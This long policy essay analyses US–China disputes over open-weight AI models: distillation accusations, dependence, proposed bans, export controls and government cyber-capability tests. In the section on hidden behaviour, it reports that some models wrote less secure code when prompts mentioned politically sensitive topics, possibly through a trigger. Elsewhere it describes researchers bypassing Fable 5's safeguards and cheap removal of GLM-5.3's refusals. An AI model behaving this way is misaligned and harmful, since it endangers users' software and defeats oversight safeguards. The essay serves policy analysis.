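The American side had published little to support its case. AInauten's *Treasury threatens sanctions after White House claims Moonshot distilled Anthropic’s Fable* noted that no public evidence had yet accompanied the charge against Moonshot. A watermark, which is a pattern that a developer plants in its model's outputs and that can show up in a model trained on them, would be good evidence if outsiders could check it.

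On September 8, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI gave more detail in a joint advisory. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024. The agencies describe a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", that hid where requests came from, and premium subscriptions that teams of developers shared. When an American company blocked one route, the software switched to another. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

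The agencies also challenged DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million, saying it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

The advisory is specific, but its details aren't always reliable. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and neither American model came out before August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or merged two lists.

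Their conclusion that distillation is "the core" of Chinese development also goes further than their numbers support. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so billions of tokens from American models would be a tiny part of a similar model's training text. They could still matter a great deal, because the last stage of training uses far less data, and a few hundred thousand good worked answers can teach a model to reason step by step. Distillation probably saved these companies months of work, but it is much less clear that they would have failed without it.

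The agencies write that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but they do not say that it ran them. Mahmood, a witness before the House China committee in April, had gone further and described an "illicit, state-backed campaign". The difference matters for diplomacy because a government can more easily promise to restrain companies than admit to directing them.

The American complaint about distillation makes most sense as one about fraud and broken terms of use, because a complaint about the technique itself would also apply to American companies. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, based the design of its open-weight model, Inkling, largely on DeepSeek-V3, and began the later part of its training with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Asia Times reports that critics call this distillation too. They are correct, but Moonshot had published Kimi's weights,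 so Thinking Machines didn't need fake accounts to get them. Some American companies also openly help Chinese laboratories. The House report cites a Forbes estimate that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to these laboratories.

American industry didn't unite behind the government either. On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, opposing broad restrictions on open models. It had 235 corporate signatories when *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) summarised it. Google and OpenAI signed within days, although they sell mostly closed models. *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) noted that Anthropic did not. The text published by Microsoft accepts that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern, but calls for "targeted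 legal and commercial frameworks" instead of sweeping restrictions on techniques that AI developers commonly use.

Many of the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, and Microsoft rents out servers to run them on. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want distillation stopped, so commercial interests alone don't show who is right.

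So far the companies have done more about distillation than the government has. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic reported in October that it had cut by 90 to 99 percent the reasoning text that distillers could extract from its models and had banned tens of thousands of accounts. This allows a rough test of the hawks' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development. The next Chinese models should fall further behind if the claim is right, and if they don't, distillation was only a shortcut. The test is imperfect because, as Anthropic warned, distillers can move to less protected services.

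Meanwhile, the sanctions have stayed on the table. By mid-November the administration had taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies over distillation.

### Dependence and the Huawei comparison

The fourth finding is that Beijing deliberately uses open weights to make other countries dependent. The chairmen quote a State Council directive to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The chairmen say leading developers run at heavy losses and are supported by state investment funds and subsidised computing. They also see signs that free access is ending. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

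Some of this has an ordinary commercial explanation. Alibaba gives Qwen away partly to attract customers to its cloud business, and Meta's licence for its Llama models contains a commercial restriction of its own. The research institute Stanford HAI profiled four Chinese model families and found a wide range of actors with different commercial strategies and uncertain long-term viability. A government can still exploit a trend it didn't design. The chairmen have good evidence that Beijing wants influence from open models, but weaker evidence that companies publish them for that reason.

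The chairmen mainly compare Chinese open models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 a House committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen tell a similar story about DJI's drones. They think the problem will be worse with AI, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product.

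Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, gives the most careful test of the comparison with Huawei equipment and thinks it fails for the weight file itself. A carrier with Huawei equipment in its network depends on the supplier for repairs and updates, and has to worry that Beijing could disable the equipment in a war. A company with a copy of Qwen on its own machines can keep the file forever, and Alibaba can't switch it off, raise its price or see what customers type into it. Airbnb's assistant would keep working even if Beijing banned all exports of models.

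DoorDash's answers support the same conclusion. The company estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. The telecoms programme, by contrast, is still unfinished after six years. Replacing software can be tedious and expensive, but it doesn't require physical work on towers.

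The chairmen have a stronger argument about tracing. An inspector can find a Huawei radio by looking for it, and it stays a Huawei radio. But developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Qwen, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, and a buyer of a business application may not know that it contains one. Composer 2 shows that this can happen even with a well-known product whose customers are programmers.

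Sharma also thinks the comparison holds for the products and services that go with the weights. Countries that adopt a model often also need chips, cloud services, training and support, and Chinese companies are keen to sell them. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that turned out to be DeepSeek running on Huawei chips. It withdrew the announcement within a day, under American pressure. When DeepSeek released its newest model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware on the first day. Still, moving a Chinese model to American chips takes only days, so customers aren't yet tied to Chinese hardware.

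A user who has downloaded an open model still depends on its developer for the next version. Sharma argues that the power lies in "being the supplier everyone must return to", which seems to me the best form of the dependence argument.

The usual reply to the dependence argument is that restrictions would make the problem worse. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. This is a good argument against limiting what American developers publish, but it has less force against the chairmen, who want more American open models.

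### Hidden behaviour and ordinary misuse

The fifth finding is that the risks grow as Chinese models improve and that ordinary evaluations may miss some of them. The chairmen cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A standard coding test doesn't mention these topics, so a model with this fault could pass it.

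The fault may be unintentional, since training a model to be wary of certain subjects could also make it worse at unrelated tasks. But a deliberate trigger would look much the same from outside, and testers who didn't know what to type would struggle to find it even with access to the weights. This is a serious reason to keep a poorly understood model away from the software that runs a power station, but a weaker reason to worry about one used for low-stakes tasks such as rebooking holidays.

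The committees also found Chinese military tenders that called for DeepSeek and other Chinese models, and noted that major American companies use some of the same model families. The tenders are very weak evidence of risk to those companies. Chinese military researchers have allegedly used Meta's models as well, and people don't generally take this as evidence that Meta's models are unsafe for Americans.

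The remaining evidence under this finding is about misuse. The chairmen cite an assessment that GLM-5.3, from Z.ai, can build complete cyber exploits on its own. Removing its safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from about 95 percent to 3–6 percent. They also mention an attacker who reportedly used a DeepSeek model to break into South Korean banks.

These are good reasons to worry about powerful open-weight models, but they have almost nothing to do with whether American companies use Chinese ones. If Airbnb stopped using Qwen, a criminal could still download GLM-5.3. An American open-weight model with the same abilities would be just as dangerous once somebody had removed its refusals.

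The House report therefore combines problems that need different remedies. A company worried about depending on one supplier needs software that can easily switch to another model, and a competitive model to switch to. Hidden behaviour calls for better tests, records of where a model came from, and limits on the model's use in sensitive systems. The useful measures against misuse are fixing software flaws, screening orders for dangerous biological materials, and persuading developers everywhere to test models before publishing them. Chinese officials have good reason to resist losing market share, but they share the US interest in stopping criminal misuse.

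### What Washington proposes

The chairmen make 12 recommendations, including a national programme to build American open-weight models, with access to federal computing. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for the federal bans. They also propose a provenance standard and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, so that buyers can tell what they are running. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, quotes support from Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues" for the sake of a lower initial cost.

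A company like Airbnb could keep using Qwen for customer support under these rules. That restraint is sensible and may also be unavoidable. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloading the weights would be lawful, and notes that every restriction Congress has passed works through the government's own purchasing.

Several bills cover similar ground:

| Measure | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
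| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy closed American models, and consider sanctions on them | A House committee approved it in April 2026 |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Have the Commerce Department promote American open models and publish assessments of models from foreign adversaries | A House subcommittee approved it in September 2026 |
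| China FIREWALL Act | Stop federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models, or software built on them | Two representatives introduced it in October 2026 |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Bar the Pentagon from using models from ten named Chinese developers, or models derived from them | Still a proposal in October 2026 |

The defence provision shows how awkward it can be to trace a model's origins. Zhou reports that it would cover models "substantially derived" from restricted ones, including by distillation, and Moonshot is on the list. Composer 2 would presumably count. Inkling, which The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* names among the American alternatives, might count too, depending on how much Kimi-generated training data makes a model "substantially derived".

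Entity List designations also do not stop a company from publishing a model, or anyone from using what it has published. Z.ai is on the list, yet NIST called its GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. A listing can make it harder for a company to get American chips and services, which may slow its next model.

The administration has considered a milder measure. In November, Reuters reported that officials were discussing a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. The rule was meant to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Two days later, the House chairmen published their warnings, hours after Trump returned from a warm meeting with Xi in Shenzhen. The hawks are right that the models have become an object of rivalry, but in 2026 Congress pursued that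 rivalry more eagerly than the White House.

Some critics would drop the distinction between Chinese and American models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing every model for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and making access to the American market depend on the results. This would target the danger directly. It would also be easier to defend to Chinese negotiators, because an American developer could fail the same test.

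The more popular answer, supported by the chairmen and many of their critics, is to build better American open models. That would reduce dependence on Chinese models and give companies such as Hugging Face an American model to use in an emergency. But it would not reduce misuse, and could increase it if the two countries began racing to publish stronger weights.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would further complicate safety cooperation. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would promote American open models and also publish its assessment of the risks in foreign adversaries' models, including how well their safeguards prevent misuse, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). CAISI, the government's model-testing body, is part of the same department. Even if its testing were scrupulous, a Chinese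 developer warned about a dangerous flaw would be getting that warning from the department charged with promoting its competitors.

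## The case that export controls still serve safety

Defenders of export controls agree that nobody can recall a published model, but they argue that governments can still act before it is released. The developer must first train the model on chips that very few companies know how to make, and the weights stay on the developer's own machines until release.

### Acting before release

Joe Khawam worked on export controls as a State Department lawyer and now studies AI policy at the Law Reform Institute. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage in a supply chain that everyone has to pass through and few suppliers control.

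An export licence requires an exporter to get permission for a particular transfer. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can copy them without a transaction to license, and the developer can no longer trace or change the copies. Export controls therefore have to apply to things that are still scarce or private: chips, chipmaking equipment, unreleased weights, or access to a model on the developer's own servers.

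Most defenders of export controls focus on hardware. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025) lists chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and "model know-how" as things to control, and says that good controls "delay and degrade" China's ability to train and field frontier AI. Its main worry is the Chinese military, so its security argument supports the case for safety only if the delay also protects people from accidents and misuse.

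Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tries to make that connection in a post Anthropic published in July 2026. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. This danger does not depend on open weights, he writes, since the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. His second fear is that people will use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue things their developers did not intend. He writes that open weights make these risks worse, because outsiders can hardly monitor the models' use and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn".

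Amodei opposes selling China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. He relies on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers train them with more computing power, and concludes that China can't build stronger models than the United States without American chips. He makes a weaker claim about misuse, writing that withholding chips "indirectly helps" by making it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law.

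Export controls on chips serve safety only indirectly, because they don't make any model safer. At best they delay the release of a strong downloadable model that Washington can't regulate, and the delay helps only if people use it to repair software, build defences or agree on tests.

The value of a head start also depends on the danger. A company can often patch a software flaw within days of learning about it, so a few months' head start is useful. It may be less useful in biology. Amodei worries that capable models could help people turn viruses into weapons quickly, while defence takes years even in the best case. If he is right, a few months would cover only a small part of the time defenders need.

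Amodei also wants the government to crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which he says lets China partly evade the chip controls, and he wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The testing would have to be global, so even the Chinese Communist Party "would need to be on board". He thinks this may be possible because biological weapons threaten China too.

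Amodei, a prominent defender of chip controls, therefore needs Beijing's agreement, and he would seek it while withholding chips. The two aims are compatible: the United States negotiated arms treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting Soviet access to Western computers. But the controls make agreement harder because they make American safety proposals look suspect. Anthropic would also gain commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, although Amodei says that protecting American companies has never been his goal.

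### Published weights in American export law

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, generally exclude software and technology that are freely available to the public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this exclusion to one for "informational materials" in sanctions law and traces both to the value American law places on free access to information.

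The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Perkins Coie, BIS treated the amount of computation as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, and developers would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country. King & Spalding notes that the rule did not cover closed models below the threshold or any open-weight models.

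As a result, a developer with a very large model would have needed permission to share the weights with one foreign partner, but not to release them to everyone. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes its title from this inconsistency. BIS published the rule on January 13, 2025, and DeepSeek released R1 a week later.

The Trump administration never enforced the export control on model weights and preferred to promote American open models. According to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025), Kratsios suggested in August 2025 that the government opposed export controls on open-weight models.

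A future administration could try to require a license to publish model weights, but the First Amendment would be an obstacle. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the Constitution probably doesn't protect weights as speech, but they still classify restrictions on open release as prior restraints, which are government barriers to expression before it happens. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing regime.

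### The directive of June 12, 2026

The Commerce Department eventually restricted a trained model that was not available for download. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a small number of trusted partners access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before Anthropic exported or transferred either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. That covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

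The reason given in the letter was the risk of use by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters report relayed in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). The narrower trigger was that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

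Anthropic objected at once. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the flaws were minor and already known, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. But the company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

The legal basis was doubtful too. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had often sent such letters to chip exporters, but never one this broad. Harvard Law Review points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries but applied it to all foreign nationals.

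The harder legal question is whether answering a prompt exports anything. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An engineer who works directly with the weights probably receives technology in this sense, but a customer sees only the model's answers. Commerce could reply that, with enough answers, a customer can copy the model's abilities through distillation. But Harvard Law Review observes that people can also reverse-engineer software from its object code (the version computers run), which the deemed-export rule expressly excludes. Legion Legaltech, which challenged the directive in court on June 23, argued that access to a hosted model isn't a release of technology.

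The same essay suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the exclusion for widely disseminated software. This seems doubtful, because Anthropic had never given a copy of Fable 5 to any of the hundreds of millions of people who could use it.

The government withdrew the controls in stages. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that on June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and that on June 30 Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations while Anthropic negotiated wider access.

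In return, the government got better safeguards and more influence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and a share of its computing power for their research.

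### What the order could not reach

Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what had alarmed the government. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 was among those that did both.

Washington had therefore made a heavily guarded American model unavailable even to Americans, while a Chinese model with the ability in question stayed in use. Washington would have had no one to send an equivalent order to for a downloaded copy of Kimi. Moonshot isn't an American exporter, and people who already hold copies of its open models don't need its servers. By contrast, Tech Policy Press explains that when a model is hosted, its weights stay in the United States and only access to its abilities crosses the border.

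Hosting a model also creates records that investigators can use. Anthropic was keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards. A user who moved from Fable to a private copy of Kimi would still have been able to do the sort of task in the Amazon report, but without Anthropic's supervision.

The directive's wording also covered foreigners who make models safer, such as the British staff of the UK's AISI, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards before release.

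None of this refutes Khawam. The June order reached its target completely and within hours, as one would expect of a control applied before publication. That does not show whether the order addressed a real danger. Cody (2026) concludes in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the restriction was hard to sustain because comparable abilities were available elsewhere. The order would have made more sense for a model whose abilities nobody else could offer, which is how Anthropic describes Mythos 5.

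The threat of another export control order still matters. Under an executive order of June 2, companies can voluntarily submit powerful models for government review before release. HSF Kramer (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks because the government could impose export controls immediately. The review doesn't cover open-weight models, which Tech Policy Press attributes partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group representing smaller technology companies. In October the review framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it would prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, American developers would find it harder to take part in the joint testing that Amodei wants.

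### Does denial make anyone safer?

Alvin Graylin of Stanford and Jon Rosenwasser, a former US intelligence official, think export controls are the wrong approach. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), they concede that a model with strong hacking abilities could give a hostile government real advantages if its guardrails failed. But they call the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template". They argue that three years of restrictions pushed Chinese developers to build cheaper models and give them away, and that the gap with the United States narrowed.

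Controls on models would repeat the mistake with customers. If Washington can switch off a service overnight, foreign governments and companies have good reason to prefer a model they can keep using. Graylin and Rosenwasser point to what followed the June order. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted its own system as free of export-control risk.

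They say none of this was coincidence. The advertising may well have been a response, but the models can't have been, since nobody trains a competitive model overnight. The suppliers' announcements also don't show how many customers left. The damage to trust is still plausible. Hendrix reported alarm in foreign capitals about relying on American AI, and cybersecurity leaders organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, urged the administration to reverse the order.

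They also overstate the effect of a ban on foreign nationals when they write that it denies most of the American laboratories' engineers access to their flagship models. They reason that up to 70 percent of the technical staff at leading laboratories were born abroad, but the directive exempted citizens and lawful residents, and that covers many foreign-born engineers.

The worst safety consequence of denying access may be that governments see less. Tech Policy Press warned in April 2025 that sweeping controls could lead companies to move activity between jurisdictions, reducing "visibility into where models are actually going". On a smaller scale, a user who leaves a monitored American service for a private copy of an open model also reduces visibility. Mishcon de Reya (2026), replying to Amodei, adds that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced abilities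 from sophisticated attackers.

Defenders of chip controls can accept much of this criticism. Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models and has never asked for one. He distinguishes controls on models from controls on chips because a model file can be copied without removing the original, while a chip in a Virginia data centre can't also be in Shenzhen. A badly chosen order against a hosted model is therefore weak evidence about chip controls. Withholding chips from Chinese laboratories also doesn't cut off a Brazilian hospital that uses Claude, so it gives the hospital less reason to switch models than such an order would.

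Critics reply that chips matter less than they did. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that progress increasingly comes from more efficient algorithms and designs, and that Chinese laboratories are adapting to the shortage, though it grants that the controls limit their computing power. But a method that lets DeepSeek do more with 10,000 chips should also let an American company do more with 100,000, and DeepSeek publishes many of its methods. Efficiency gains can put a given dangerous ability within reach of a smaller laboratory without removing the advantage of having more chips.

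Denying China chips could serve two aims, and efficiency gains affect them differently. If the aim is to keep the United States ahead, the relative number of chips matters, so the controls can still work as training becomes more efficient. Keeping a particular ability away from criminals depends on when the first developer anywhere can train a model with that ability and publish it. That could happen next year even if the United States keeps its lead permanently.

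The narrowing gap between US and Chinese models doesn't prove that export controls have failed, because nobody can observe how strong Chinese models would have become with unlimited chips. Even an August essay in Just Security that dismissed the old politics of chokepoints accepts that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose real costs and delays and preserve some leverage, and disputes only that they can decide who leads in AI.

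That leverage has limits. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, which gives Beijing leverage that American export controls can't remove. They also question the belief that China won't regulate its own developers. Chinese rules require a security assessment and a filing before a company offers a generative model to the public, and more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. Since the government already reviews models at home, it may not need to be forced into talking about tests, although its reviewers look for politically unwelcome content as well as danger.

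The decision to publish a Chinese open-weight model is the last effective chance to control it, and American law doesn't govern that decision. Chip controls can postpone it and threats of sanctions might influence it, but only the developer and the Chinese government can block publication. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the export restrictions Beijing was apparently considering would extend to open-weight models.

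## Did the chip controls fail, or did they buy time?

Some supporters of the chip controls hoped to stop China from building strong models at all. By that measure the controls have failed, since DeepSeek R1, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are all strong by any standard that made sense in 2022. It is harder to say whether the controls have achieved the more modest aims of preserving an American lead or delaying the spread of dangerous abilities, because that requires estimating the lead or delay in months.

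The usual measure is the lag, the number of months between the release of a closed-weight model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it on a given test. The lag approximates the gap between the United States and China only because the strongest closed models are American and the strongest open ones are Chinese. OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, also trailed the best closed models, even though no export rule limited OpenAI's chips.

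### Seventy hacking tasks and a simulated network

The most careful estimates of the lag are for hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both released in the first half of 2026, with a series of closed models. The institute tested the models on 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight require an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

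At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The institute also ran the models on simulated networks. In one, called "The Last Ones", the model starts with a foothold in a company's network of about 20 machines and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. The lag of 4 to 7 months is based on both kinds of test. In the institute's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months.

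V4-Pro did worse than the headline range of 4 to 7 months suggests. On the simulated network it scored below Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking. The range therefore describes GLM-5.2. That is the right model for worst-case planning, because an attacker can download whichever model is best, but the estimate then depends heavily on a single release.

UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan. The networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. However, the institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. The 2025 tests were internal, so outsiders can't easily check how much the lag has narrowed.

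Every lag shows which past model an open model has caught up with, but gives little indication of how far ahead the current leaders are. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had been out for about two months and had produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute has recorded.

### Kimi K3 against the leading models

A joint test of Kimi K3 by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), published a week after the model's launch, shows the distance to the leaders more clearly. The main test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws found since 2023 in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can.

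Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The score is the share of flags a model collects across 41 browser flaws. Each flaw has 16 flags, ranging from reaching the faulty code, through crashing the program, to arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the flaws, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20.

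On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models do so six or seven times in ten, but one success in ten is enough for an attacker with many targets. Although UK AISI and CAISI place Kimi K3 "significantly below" the frontier, they reach the worrying conclusion that it can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone gives it initial access.

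The institutes call the results preliminary. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and its hosting of the model limited which tests the institutes could run, so Kimi K3's overall cyber rating comes from ExploitBench alone. Small differences in score also mean little. Two weeks earlier, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21 on the same benchmark, rather than 24. The gap between 32 and 76 is far too large for a difference of that size to matter.

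The institutes also tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. This is the right way to compare what the two countries' developers can build, but it overstates the difference for a criminal, because he would face those safeguards when using the public American version and few obstacles when using a downloaded Chinese model.

### Does GLM-5.3 match Mythos Preview?

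Four weeks after Kimi K3, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards.

The claim that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic. On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models "have now arrived". They say that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits without human help.

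Saying that GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview belong in the same class is a weaker claim than saying they score the same. CAISI's September 17 assessment ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models, but it could still be well behind Mythos Preview. Anthropic also has a stake in the comparison, because it competes with Z.ai and wants tighter rules on capable open models.

Later tests confirm a big improvement but don't settle whether the two are equal. On October 30, Japan's AI safety institute published an evaluation in which GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Doubling CAISI's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2 would give about 43, slightly above the 41 that CAISI measured for GPT-5.5 and well below Mythos Preview's 57. This estimate is rough because the Japanese and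 American scores may not be comparable.

The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model. However, counting a scenario as completed after a single success is generous, and GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

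If Anthropic is right, the lag was between four and five months. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* dates the announcement of Mythos Preview to April 7. GLM-5.3 appeared on August 14, a little over four months later, and its weights were due at the end of that month, nearly five months after the announcement. If GLM-5.3 is somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview, the real lag is longer and had not ended when the weights came out.

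Defenders used those months. Fasano and colleagues say that organisations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is the best evidence so far that a delay of a few months can be worthwhile, although finding a flaw doesn't fix it. Anthropic's decision to restrict the model helped create that delay. If the company had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers wouldn't have needed to wait for Z.ai, however few chips Z.ai had.

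### Outside cybersecurity

UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 more broadly and found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That is a lag of about six months, compared with four for cyber alone. UK AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data on models released up to October 2025 and put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

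These averages hide large differences between tests, as some of CAISI's scores show:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewriting software tools in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing faults in public code | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad science problems | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
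| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Advanced school mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The mathematics test can't separate the models because they all score close to the maximum, so similar scores there don't mean that there is no lag. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes the same problem in cybersecurity, where nearly saturated benchmarks at first hid how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at building exploits.

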